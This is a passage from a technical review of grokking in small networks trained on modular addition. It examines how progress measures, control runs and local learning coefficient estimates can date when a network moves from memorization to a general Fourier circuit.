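The Gini coefficient of the norms is 0 when they are all equal and 1 − 1/N when only one of the N norms is nonzero. For example, it is 0.375 for the list 1, 1, 1, 5 and 0.75 for the list 0, 0, 0, 8. If five of 56 frequencies had equal nonzero norms and the rest had norms of zero, the coefficient would be about 0.91.

Unlike the two losses, the Gini coefficient doesn't require a list of key frequencies. An observer could compute it during the run if they already knew to look for waves.

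### The mainline run, phase by phase

During **memorization**, from epoch 0 to 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it will eventually use. The Gini coefficients stay fairly flat. Balcells reports that training loss drops below 10⁻⁶ after just over 1,000 epochs, so the network has fitted its training set well before this phase ends.

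During **circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400), excluded loss stops falling and begins to rise, and the sum of squared weights declines smoothly. Training and test loss stay flat. Since the network keeps its performance on the training pairs while becoming more dependent on the key frequencies, the Fourier circuit must be replacing the lookup table. The change is gradual, since each cosine's coefficient grew smoothly when Nanda and colleagues fitted the five cosines to the logits at successive checkpoints.

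Restricted loss begins to fall during this phase, but at no clear point. Accuracy with only the key frequencies is also higher than the network's ordinary accuracy during training. Nanda and colleagues conclude that, if the noise is ignored, the network can generalize before it removes that noise. They take the shrinking weights as a sign that weight decay probably drives the circuit's formation.

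**Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly and the sum of squared weights falls much faster than before. The Gini coefficients, which had risen slowly, now rise sharply as the weights at other frequencies disappear. Excluded loss levels off. Restricted loss keeps falling, and its slope changes at about the point where test loss starts to drop. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which favours the circuit's smaller weights.

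The timing agrees with Balcells's description of the stored losses, in which test loss starts to fall sharply shortly before epoch 10,000 and drops below 10⁻⁶ at around epoch 14,000. The curves then settle into a final stable phase.

| Curve | At epoch 1,400 | At epoch 9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Turns from falling to rising | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | No clear change | Bends as test loss starts to drop |
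| Gini coefficients | No clear change | Begin to rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Begins a smooth decline | Declines faster |

Only excluded loss and the sum of squared weights mark the first boundary. Excluded loss is easier to interpret because it changes direction there for a reason specific to the algorithm, whereas the sum of squared weights could fall for many reasons. At the second boundary, all four curves change, but so does test loss, which takes much less compute. The Gini coefficient therefore adds little warning on this run, though it helps explain what the network is doing during the jump.

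Restricted loss is the hardest to turn into a detector. It starts falling before test accuracy jumps, but it falls over such a long period that the measured lead depends almost entirely on the threshold. It also keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the circuit is still improving after the circuit formation phase has ended.

The stored run has a checkpoint every 100 epochs, which limits how precisely anyone can date these changes. Nanda and colleagues identified the phases from these same curves, so the close match between the curves and the phase boundaries isn't independent evidence for either.

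### Other seeds, depths and primes

The four other runs of the mainline setup look much the same, although cleanup comes at a different time in each. In every run, restricted loss falls ahead of test loss, and the Gini coefficients rise slowly at first and then quickly during cleanup. The ablations of the finished networks agree closely too:

| Seed | Test loss | Loss without key frequencies | Loss with only key frequencies |
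|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

However, for these four seeds Nanda and colleagues plotted restricted loss and the Gini coefficients over training, but not excluded loss or the sum of squared weights, which mark the first boundary in the mainline run. The replication is therefore good evidence for the start of cleanup and much weaker evidence for the start of circuit formation.

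"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" plots excluded loss for a typical run without weight decay, where the network memorized but never grokked. Excluded loss did not rise, which the paper takes to mean that the Fourier circuit didn't form. This result is valuable for a detector because it shows that excluded loss gave no false alarm when there was no transition. But it is only one run, and the network's regularization differed from that of the mainline network. A stricter test would use runs with the same weight decay as the mainline run that fail to grok for some other reason, such as too little training data.

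Adding a second layer makes the curves harder to read. Two-layer networks are prone to "slingshots", an instability that Nanda and colleagues suspect arises when gradients of very different sizes interact with an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW. They also induced slingshots in a one-layer network by computing the loss at lower numerical precision. They show excluded loss for only one two-layer run, where it still changes fairly smoothly before the network groks. The two-layer networks also ended up less alike, with final test losses between 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.065.

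At p = 109, Nanda and colleagues saw exactly the same behaviour as in the mainline run. At p = 53, grokking required stronger weight decay, and the networks again learned three or four key frequencies. At p = 401, the networks generalized immediately, so there was no long interval to divide into phases.

The Gini coefficient is hard to compare across these setups. In the finished networks it was 0.68–0.78 for the embedding at p = 109 but only 0.56–0.67 at p = 53. Part of the gap arises because there are only 26 frequencies at p = 53, so a few key frequencies make up a larger share of them. Dropout causes a more serious problem. Two networks trained with 50% dropout reached test losses below 10⁻⁸, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were just 0.25 and 0.26, so a detector that required a sparse embedding would miss both.

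The timing of the phases depends heavily on the setup, even when the task is the same. *ExPLAIND* (2025) revisits the three phases by attributing a network's behaviour to its parts, training examples and training steps. It also uses a transformer trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113. Training accuracy is nearly perfect by about step 800, and test accuracy reaches 100% at step 1,939. The delay between them is shorter than the mainline run's memorization phase alone. Training ended at that point, so there is no stable phase to compare with the one after epoch 14,000 in the mainline run.

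### Other groups

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the measures would work beyond modular addition. Their main network, which composes the permutations in S5, has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. They trained it for 250,000 epochs on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The two losses use representations instead of frequencies. The ablations also come earlier in the network, filtering the neurons' activity rather than the logits and then passing the result to the output weights. For restricted loss, they keep a 17-dimensional subspace, with 16 dimensions for the "standard" representation and one for the "sign" representation.

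The same three phases appear, though on a very different timescale. Memorization lasts until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation runs from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaks at the end of memorization, declines smoothly during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. Excluded loss starts rising after memorization, as in the mainline run, but keeps rising during cleanup instead of levelling off.

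The main difference is in restricted loss. It has started to fall by the end of circuit formation, before test accuracy jumps, but it gives little or no warning for most of that phase, which lasts almost 85,000 epochs. Anyone relying on it would date the circuit's formation far too late.

Part of the reason may be that the network learns its two representations at very different times. Chughtai and colleagues also tracked "logit similarity", the correlation between the network's logits and those that each representation predicts. The sign representation appears around epoch 250, while the network is still memorizing, and the standard one around epoch 50,000. The sign of a permutation is only whether it consists of an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing it narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 60, which can lower the loss from 4.79 to 4.09 at best, so restricted loss falls little when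 the network learns the first part of the circuit. The sign matters much more in combination with the standard representation. Removing the sign representation from the finished network's logits raises the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0006.

Chughtai and colleagues describe the phases as partially overlapping, and the early arrival of the sign representation is a clear example. Stander and colleagues dispute their interpretation of the S5 network. If the network uses cosets, restricted and excluded loss may still separate generalization from memorization, but they would not be tracking the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

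They also plot the ratio of test loss to restricted loss. It rises during memorization, because test loss climbs while restricted loss stays constant. During cleanup it varies and then falls sharply as the leftover memorization disappears. A large ratio means the circuit has developed faster than the network has removed the noise, as in the third row of the toy table. With another random seed, the S5 network grokked twice. Test loss first fell as the standard circuit emerged from the memorized solution, plateaued while the network learned a five-dimensional representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. A single boundary between circuit formation and cleanup doesn't fit a run like this, and a detector that fires only once will miss one of the two transitions.

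Chughtai and colleagues also computed both losses in a larger comparison of 56 final networks, with four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. Excluded loss was higher than the loss from uniform guessing in every network, so none of them could do the task without its key representations.

Restricted loss did less well, and it failed on addition modulo 113. For S5, the networks without attention had an average test loss of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and an average restricted loss of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the restriction helped. But the transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which had the same architecture as the mainline network, had an average test loss of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and an average restricted loss of 0.021, nearly 80,000 times higher. For addition modulo 118, the average restricted loss was even higher, at 0.255, mostly because one seed had a loss of 1.01.

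In the five mainline runs, by contrast, restricting the logits always lowered the loss. The results may differ because Chughtai and colleagues filter the neurons instead of the logits, but that can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues also limited the mainline neurons to waves in a + b, and the loss fell by 77%. Whatever its cause, the discrepancy affects any detector with a fixed threshold. A rule that required a restricted loss below 0.01 would reject the final checkpoints of three of the four transformers trained on addition modulo 113, although all four had test losses below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

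## How far the three phases can serve as ground truth

A detector's offset from epoch 1,400 or epoch 9,400 is only as reliable as that date. Nanda and colleagues have direct evidence of how the finished mainline network adds, because they removed or replaced parts of it and measured the effect on the loss. Their evidence for the phases is less direct. They dated the circuit's formation to epochs 1,400 to 9,400 using summary curves computed from earlier checkpoints, and their neuron-by-neuron fits describe only the final weights. A researcher can therefore be nearly certain how the network adds at epoch 40,000 but unsure what it was doing at epoch 2,000.

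### Boundaries drawn from the detectors

Nanda and colleagues placed the phase boundaries by inspecting the four curves described above. A detector that fires when excluded loss turns from falling to rising will therefore fire at about epoch 1,400, with an offset close to zero. The offset would be close to zero wherever the turn occurred, because they used the turn to place the boundary. The same is true of a detector based on the bend in restricted loss at epoch 9,400, so the mainline phases can't validate either detector.

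The weight norm has a similar problem, since Nanda and colleagues also matched each phase to an inflection point in it. They did not use curvature or the local learning coefficient to define the phases, so both can fairly be compared with the phase boundaries. Agreement would show only that these measures change when the four curves do, which might be true of any statistic that depends on the size of the weights.

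Running more seeds helps test whether a detector can find the start of cleanup, which comes at a different time in each of the five runs. It helps much less for the end of memorization, which comes near epoch 1,400 in all five, so a detector that always reported epoch 1,400 would score almost perfectly. Varying the amount of training data probably wouldn't solve this problem, because Nanda and colleagues found that their networks memorize at about the same rate whatever fraction of the data they train on. A fair test needs runs in which memorization ends at clearly different times, perhaps with different learning rates or architectures.

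### Hindsight in the key frequencies

Calculating either loss requires a list of frequencies that researchers read off the trained network. An observer at epoch 5,000 would not know that the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or even that there were five of them, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56. Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them.

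Choosing the frequencies in hindsight is acceptable for dating something that has already happened, but it biases the record towards whatever survived. If the network built part of a circuit at another frequency and later dropped it, restricted loss would discard that part as noise, and excluded loss would count it as memorization. The list of frequencies also involves some judgement, because it leaves out the sixth frequency in the mainline embedding. Weight decay would have erased an unused direction long before epoch 40,000, so the network presumably still uses this one slightly.

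Taking the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies removes the need for a list of the key frequencies. But this still requires knowing in advance that the network will solve the task with waves, and that hindsight is more useful than knowing which frequencies it will use.

### Where a gradual change begins

Nanda and colleagues describe "three continuous phases" in their abstract but "three discrete phases" in their author contributions note. "Continuous" fits the curves better, and Chughtai and colleagues, who found the same sequence in S5, called the phases partially overlapping. Nanda and colleagues give no explicit rule for choosing the mainline dates, so another reader of the same curves could reasonably place them a few hundred epochs away.

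Even an exactly located turn in excluded loss would not show when the circuit started to form. Deleting the key frequencies leaves the memorized part, so excluded loss keeps falling for as long as memorization strengthens, whether or not the circuit is forming. In the simplified network from the worked example above, the memorized part and the circuit each raise the correct logit by some margin. If the memorized margin grows from 14 to 16 while the circuit's margin grows from 0 to 2, excluded loss falls from 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Restricted loss falls from 4.73 to 2.78 over the same period because the circuit is forming, but someone looking only at excluded loss would conclude that the network was just memorizing.

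The turn at epoch 1,400 is therefore better read as the point where memorization peaks. In the mainline run, restricted loss stays high until then, which suggests that the circuit is still weak, though it may already exist.

A statistical rule could replace inspection by eye. Barez and colleagues describe latent state models, which fit a hidden Markov model (one that moves between a few unobserved states) to several training metrics and split the run where the state changes. This would give repeatable dates, but the test would be circular again if the metrics included restricted and excluded loss.

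### The test-accuracy jump as a substitute boundary

Most detector studies avoid these problems by measuring offsets from the test-accuracy jump. Anyone can date the jump on any task with a test set, without reverse-engineering the network, and everyone who uses the same threshold gets the same date. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025), for example, dates generalization to the epoch at which test accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum. It dates the fit to the training data in the same way, and calls a run grokking if the gap between the two dates is longer than the time the network took to fit the training data. Even this method requires a little hindsight, because nobody knows the maximum until the run ends.

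Measuring an alarm only against the jump in test accuracy can hide how late it comes in circuit formation. An alarm at epoch 8,000 of the mainline run comes about 2,000 epochs before the jump, since test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000, so a study that used the jump would report an early warning. The alarm also comes 1,400 epochs before cleanup starts. But it comes 6,600 epochs after circuit formation starts, when more than four fifths of that phase has passed. It therefore gives useful notice of the rise in test accuracy but is too late for someone who wants to intervene before the circuit forms.

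Test accuracy also jumps when the circuit outweighs the leftover memorization, which can happen because the circuit grew or because the memorization shrank. A detector of growth and a detector of shrinkage could have the same lead time before the jump, so lead time alone would not distinguish them.

Accuracy can also make a transition look more sudden than it is. Barez and colleagues note that exact-match accuracy can change abruptly while the underlying log-likelihood improves smoothly, and they suggest checking continuous metrics. The mainline run passes this check because its test loss also drops suddenly.

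Averaging the loss over a whole task can hide a transition. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Most bumps in its average loss match a sudden improvement in one digit of the answer. But one digit's improvement around step 270 isn't visible in the average because it overlaps with the end of another that began around step 150. If a detector fired at step 270, anyone who had only the average would think it was a false alarm.

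### A check that uses no key frequencies

The attribution method in *ExPLAIND* requires neither the key frequencies nor the two losses. At each training step, the change in the network's output for a given input equals the gradient of that output, averaged along the step, multiplied by the change in the weights. AdamW's change in the weights is a sum of one term for each training example's gradient and one for weight decay. Summing over all steps therefore splits the final output into its value before training, a contribution from each combination of training example, step and weight, and separate contributions from weight decay.

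The split is exact except for the averaging, which the researchers approximate using a finite number of points. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification they checked for their modular-addition transformer, but with ten it reproduced only 75%.

Grouped by layer, the contributions show that the output layer dominates memorization. The attention and linear layers peak next, just before a second peak in the output layer. The embedding gains influence later and keeps gaining slightly until the end, while every other layer's influence falls. Contributions from the training data and from weight decay both peak near step 1,700, and after that weight decay contributes more. This broadly matches the sequence Nanda and colleagues described, in which a circuit grows in the middle of the network and weight decay drives the last stage.

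The start of circuit formation fits less well. Cyclic patterns, in which a training example's influence on a prediction depends on how far apart their answers are, appear around steps 450–500. Training accuracy doesn't get close to 100% until about step 800, so some of the structure seems to form while the network is still memorizing. Elsewhere the researchers place the patterns after memorization, so they may consider memorization largely finished by steps 450–500. At first, influence is strongest between examples whose answers differ by multiples of about two. Later the pattern stretches towards a single cycle over all 113 answers, so a measure built only from the final pattern could miss some of the early structure.

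The researchers also revise the description of the last phase. In their account, the network not only removes memorized answers but also aligns its embedding and output layers around a representation that the middle layers have already built.

They acknowledge that their method is not designed to explain causes, so their transplant experiments matter more. They started new networks from random weights, except for an attention layer and a first linear layer copied from the finished network. These networks generalized within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorization phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect. Layers copied from step 1,539, which was 400 steps before test accuracy reached 100%, also led to rapid generalization, but with slightly lower final accuracy.

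The size of the weights could also explain this, because trained layers differ from random ones in size as well as content, and shrinking the initial weights can remove the delay by itself. Copying the layers with their entries shuffled would test this explanation. Size less naturally explains the reverse experiment, in which the researchers put the finished embedding and output layers into intermediate checkpoints. This improved predictions, while swapping in other combinations of layers made them worse. The middle layers at those checkpoints must already have contained something that the finished outer layers could use.

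Together, the experiments are good evidence of hidden progress before the network generalizes fully. They can't confirm the dates from the mainline run, because they come from another run with a much shorter delay.

### Why the network changes methods

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposes a reason for the changeover, similar to Nanda and colleagues' speculation about the weights that memorizing requires. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Weight decay favours the general rule above a critical dataset size and memorization below it.

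This led to two unusual predictions, and Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that generalizes returns to poor test accuracy when training continues on too few examples. The other was "semi-grokking", in which a network trained on roughly the critical amount of data generalizes late and only partly.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence for an explanation than a fit made afterwards to the mainline curves. But both predictions concern which circuit dominates for a given amount of data. They make it more plausible that two circuits compete under weight decay, but they don't show when any stage of that competition occurs. Ungrokking would also be a useful test for detectors because the memorizing circuit replaces the generalizing one, the reverse of grokking, so excluded loss should fall and restricted loss should rise.

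### Theories that derive the stages

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the order of memorization and feature learning for modular addition itself. Early in training, a sufficiently wide network behaves much like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing inputs with a fixed similarity measure. For a neural network, this measure is the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the gradient of the output for one input by the gradient for the other.

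"Why Do You Grok?" proves that kernel methods that treat all the numbers alike can fit the training data but can't generalize well on modular addition unless they see at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. To do better, the network has to stop behaving like a kernel method and learn new features. For a regression version of the task, the kernel methods need nearly all the examples. For the classification version, which the mainline run uses, the bound is less specific, so it doesn't by itself rule out early generalization from 30% of the pairs.

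In their experiments, as the theory predicts, the kernel of two-layer networks barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then it changed drastically. Simple transformers also left the kernel regime only after fitting. Computing this change on the mainline checkpoints would be a good test of the boundary at epoch 1,400, because it doesn't involve Fourier frequencies. The early cyclic patterns in *ExPLAIND* and the sign representation that appeared around epoch 250 of the S5 run are harder to reconcile with a clean order in which feature learning follows fitting. Early feature learning may be too weak to show in the kernel's total change.

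*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the stages in a much simpler problem with no arithmetic. Each input has one "core" feature, which always reveals the label but has a small amplitude ε, and many random "nuisance" features unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the core feature by two weights, u and v, and adds a weighted sum of the nuisance features. The coefficient θ = εuv measures how much of the core feature the model has learned, and its target value is 1.

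The nuisance weights adjust quickly and fit the training labels through chance correlations. θ grows much more slowly, over a time of order 1/ε. Test accuracy depends on both:

test accuracy = Φ(θ/‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the norm of the nuisance weights and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fitting the training data, learning the feature and reaching high test accuracy are therefore separate events. With 400 training examples and 360 nuisance features, θ has to reach about 0.83 before test accuracy reaches 95%. At θ = 0.5 test accuracy would be only about 63%, if the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ, as they do in the slow phase of the theory. Weight decay can also hold θ permanently below 0.83, and then the model never reaches 95% despite having learned part of the feature.

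θ grows approximately along a logistic curve, which has no natural starting point. Starting from 0.001 without weight decay, it reaches 0.1 after 4.7 units of time, 0.5 after 6.9 and 0.9 after 9.1. Even someone who knows the equations has to choose a level of θ before they can say when the feature was learned. The phase boundaries in the mainline run are probably at least as arbitrary.

This theory supports the idea that a useful feature can develop well before test accuracy shows it. It gives less support to the mainline account of weight decay's role, because the model can grok without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents grokking.

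### Control runs

Detectors can also be tested by separating circuit formation from the delay. In the run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, so there was apparently no circuit to detect. Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, proportional to the weights' absolute values, and none of those networks grokked. They speculate that this penalty confines computation to a few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm requires it to be spread out. Since an ℓ1 penalty also pushes weights towards zero, these runs would be a useful control for detectors based on weight norm.

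With plenty of training data, the circuit forms without a delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 60% of the pairs, training and test loss fell together, but the network still used four key frequencies, and cosines explained 96.4% of its logit variance. At p = 401, networks trained on 10% of the pairs never generalized, while those trained on 20% generalized immediately. A detector can therefore be tested on two runs that differ only in the amount of data, one that most likely memorizes without forming a circuit and one that forms a circuit without a delay.

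Changing the amount of data also changes what the network has to fit. Manning-Coe and colleagues avoided this by changing only the size of the initial weights, which they multiplied by a scale factor. Their networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. By their definition, grokking appeared at a factor of about 0.4, and networks with smaller factors learned "steadily". Mohamadi and colleagues also found that shrinking the initial weights could eliminate the gap between training and test accuracy.

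To compare the finished networks, Manning-Coe and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each neuron's weights and computed the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio equals 1 if a neuron uses a single wave, ½ if it uses a sine and a cosine equally, and almost 0 if it uses all waves equally. The mean was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so neurons in both kinds of network relied mainly on the sine and cosine of one frequency. In the grokking runs, the ratio rose throughout the plateau, while accuracy and loss did not improve.

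At the small batch size used for most of the experiments, however, networks that started with small weights kept their accuracy under heavier pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) than networks that had grokked. A detector could therefore settle at different values for the two kinds of network even though their features are the same. Compressibility also peaked during training, at 67% above its final level in grokking runs and 50% above it in steady ones. Since the peak appears with or without a delay, it isn't specific to grokking.

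The same researchers found the reverse case, a delay without any visible feature development. They trained a convolutional network to classify snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of up and down spins that physicists use to study magnets, as ordered or disordered. The finished network's neurons correlated with the energy of the grid, but this correlation stayed roughly constant throughout the plateau and improved only when the network generalized. The researchers built the measure by hand, so it could have missed other kinds of progress. Still, a circuit isn't necessarily forming during a long plateau.

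A sound detector should behave differently on these runs depending on what it is meant to detect:

| Run | Detector of circuit formation | Detector of cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 10% or 20% of the pairs, p = 113 | Unclear | Stays silent |
| 60% of the pairs or more, p = 113 | Fires as both losses fall | Stays silent |
| Small initial weights | Fires as both accuracies rise | Stays silent |
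| Ising snapshots | Stays silent until the plateau ends | Fires near the end of the plateau |

The unclear entry matters because researchers can easily produce runs that don't grok by using small training sets. With weight decay, a network trained on 20% of the pairs might build part of a circuit and never finish it, or it might have generalized if training had continued past epoch 40,000. An alarm during such a run is certainly false as a prediction that test accuracy will rise within the run. To decide whether it is also false as a report of circuit formation, researchers would need to compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and use the largest value, because there is no finished circuit to show which frequencies matter.

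## Local learning coefficient estimates during grokking

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which was not used to define the three phases, measures how tightly a low training loss constrains the weights. A lookup table of several thousand sums should constrain them more than one general rule does, so the LLC should fall when a network moves from the table to the rule. Estimating it requires only the weights and the training data, not a test set or a list of key frequencies. Researchers have seen such a fall in small networks trained on modular addition. But the estimates depend heavily on how the sampling is done, and in one setup the weight norm, which takes very little compute, followed much the same curve.

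### Volume and free energy

Take a set of weights w* at which the loss has a local minimum, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of that minimum. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the power that governs how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which usually makes only a small correction.

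If the loss depends on one weight as w², the weights within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2√ε and λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first volume by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. An ordinary minimum that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2, so we can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

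The learning coefficient of a neural network is usually well below d/2, because many different weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which deals with models of this kind.

The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for every set of weights and updates it according to how well those weights predict n training examples. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's total (unnormalized) probability, so a Bayesian learner prefers regions where it is low. To leading order,

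F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss. With 1,124 training sums, which is 40% of the addition table modulo 53, ln n is about 7. A solution whose λ is lower by 100 could then have an average loss 0.62 higher and still have the same free energy. When two solutions both have a training loss near zero, the one with the lower λ wins.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this to memorizing and generalizing solutions. But they point out that the theory describes behavior as n grows, whereas in grokking n stays fixed and training time grows. The theory can predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when gradient descent will reach it.

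They bridge part of this gap with the known approximation that training on small random batches behaves like noisy Bayesian sampling. The noise disappears when every update uses the whole training set, as in the mainline run. So even if the LLC fell during that run, this argument would not explain why.

### The sampling estimator

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with 100,000 weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the estimator that later studies use, in a paper first released in 2023. It perturbs the weights around a checkpoint θ̂ and measures how much the loss rises on average:

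λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at θ̂).

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the weights by

−(η/2) [nβ ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ̂)] + √η × random noise.

The gradient ∇L pulls the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in random directions. If the noise keeps raising the loss despite the gradient, the low-loss region is narrow and the estimate is high.

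The experimenter has to choose four kinds of setting:

- The **step size** η. If it is too large the sampler becomes unstable, and if it is too small the weights hardly move and the estimate is close to zero.
- The **localization strength** γ, which keeps the samples near the checkpoint.
- The **inverse temperature** β. A larger value holds the samples at lower loss. The usual default is 1/ln n.
- The **chain length**, meaning the number of steps in each sampling run, how many of the first steps to discard, and how many independent runs to average.

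A single weight with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, shows why these choices matter. Its true λ is ½ for any positive h, but after long enough sampling the estimator gives ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ). Cullen and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.43 and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.03. Raising γ to 50 cuts the first contribution to 0.19. The estimator therefore gives more weight to directions with higher curvature, and nβ and γ determine how much curvature a direction needs to contribute close to ½.

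This also weakens one of the LLC's theoretical advantages. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the weights, but the soft count does, because rescaling a weight changes the loss's curvature along it.

Cullen and colleagues varied only γ and the step size for one trained network, and the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that comparisons between estimates are meaningful only when every setting is held constant, and that even then the absolute values are hard to compare with theory.

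Chains that are too short can also distort the estimate. In a perfectly flat direction, only the pull towards the checkpoint limits how far the samples spread, and the spread takes roughly 2/(ηγ) steps to level off. At Cullen and colleagues' step size of η = 0.0001, that is 4,000 steps, but each of their chains runs for 700, so the samples are still spreading through the flatter directions when the chains end. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also studies addition modulo 53 and uses the same γ, but with a step size of 0.003 it needs only about 130 steps, and its chains run for 500.

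The estimator is reasonably accurate on problems with known exact answers. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, recovered 99% of the true value on average across 14 small linear networks, although they had calibrated the sampler against those same values. For a linear network with 100 inputs and a bottleneck of width r, theory predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r², about 13% too low.

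He also tested polynomials of increasing degree and again got estimates below the expected half per coefficient. He suggests that different coefficients can produce the same function on a short interval, but this is wrong because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. With 500 data points, the data can't determine every coefficient once the degree reaches 500. At lower degrees, a more likely reason for the low estimates is that high-degree coefficients barely affect the loss on a short interval, so they add little to the soft count.

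### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum. Most training checkpoints are not minima, so the sampler can move downhill to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint.

Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is linear with gradient g. The samples settle a distance nβg/γ downhill, and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a gradient of just 0.1 gives −1.8, enough to cancel the contributions of about four well-curved directions. A negative volume exponent has no meaning in the theory, so the estimate is instead a mixture of steepness and curvature.

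Even the final checkpoint of the mainline run is not a true minimum of the training loss, because larger logits would always lower that loss slightly. Weight decay stops the weights from growing further, and the estimator doesn't include weight decay unless the experimenter adds it. The gradient becomes tiny once the network fits its training data, which limits the resulting error in the estimate. But the curvature also becomes tiny, so the estimate then depends on how far the noise has to push the weights before the network gets training sums wrong.

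An LLC curve over training is therefore best treated as a statistic in its own right. The theory inspired it, but experiments have to show that it is useful.

### Rules and lookup tables

Panickssery and Vaintrob made some of the earliest local learning coefficient estimates for modular addition at a hackathon in October 2023. They began with fully trained networks, where the theory is most likely to apply, and used primes p up to 53. For networks that generalized, the estimate grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p. The theoretical minimum for their architecture was 4p. They thought the factor of two might arise because the low-loss weights near their solutions implemented at least two Fourier circuits at once.

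For comparison, they trained networks on a random table, in which the answer for a and b was arbitrary except that swapping a and b left it unchanged. With no rule to find, a network can only memorize. The estimate grew roughly with the square of p, and up to p = 25 it was close to 0.8p² plus a constant. Since they trained on 80% of the table's p² entries, the estimate rose by about one unit of λ for every memorized entry. Above p = 25 the quadratic fit got worse, perhaps because the networks were too small to memorize everything.

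At p = 25, these trends give an LLC of about 200 for a rule and 500 for a lookup table. If they carried over to the mainline run, with its 3,830 training sums and p = 113, the LLC would fall from about 3,800 to about 900. This is a long extrapolation, to a transformer with a different training fraction and much stronger weight decay, but it suggests the fall should be large enough to see.

The number of circuits a network learned had surprisingly little effect on its LLC estimate. At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circuits, and their estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected this to hold only for moderate regularization. In their simple statistical model, the LLC grows in proportion to the number of circuits when regularization is strong. The mainline setup, with a weight decay of 1, may well be strongly regularized, so a threshold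 chosen on a run with three key frequencies might not suit one with five.

### Following the LLC through training

Panickssery and Vaintrob then estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training. To limit the downhill drift, they restricted the sampler to steps at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint. The resulting curve followed the test loss, although the sampler used only training data.

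A reader of these results objected that the LLC curve doesn't show when the network starts to generalize. Test loss rises over the first five checkpoints and then falls sharply. The LLC begins to climb faster somewhere in the first five to ten checkpoints, but the curve has no distinct feature at the turning point, and the falling training loss alone could explain the climb.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss at weights sampled nearby, then multiplies the difference by nβ. If the checkpoint's loss falls by 1 and the sampled loss stays the same, the estimate rises by nβ. A rise in the LLC while the network is fitting its training data may therefore reflect little more than the falling training loss. Changes in the LLC are more informative later in the run, when training loss is flat.

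Van Wingerden and colleagues have since released DevInterp, a software package for estimating LLCs. In a replication with that package, the LLC estimate, computed on training data, again closely tracked the test loss of a small grokking network.

### The weight norm as a control

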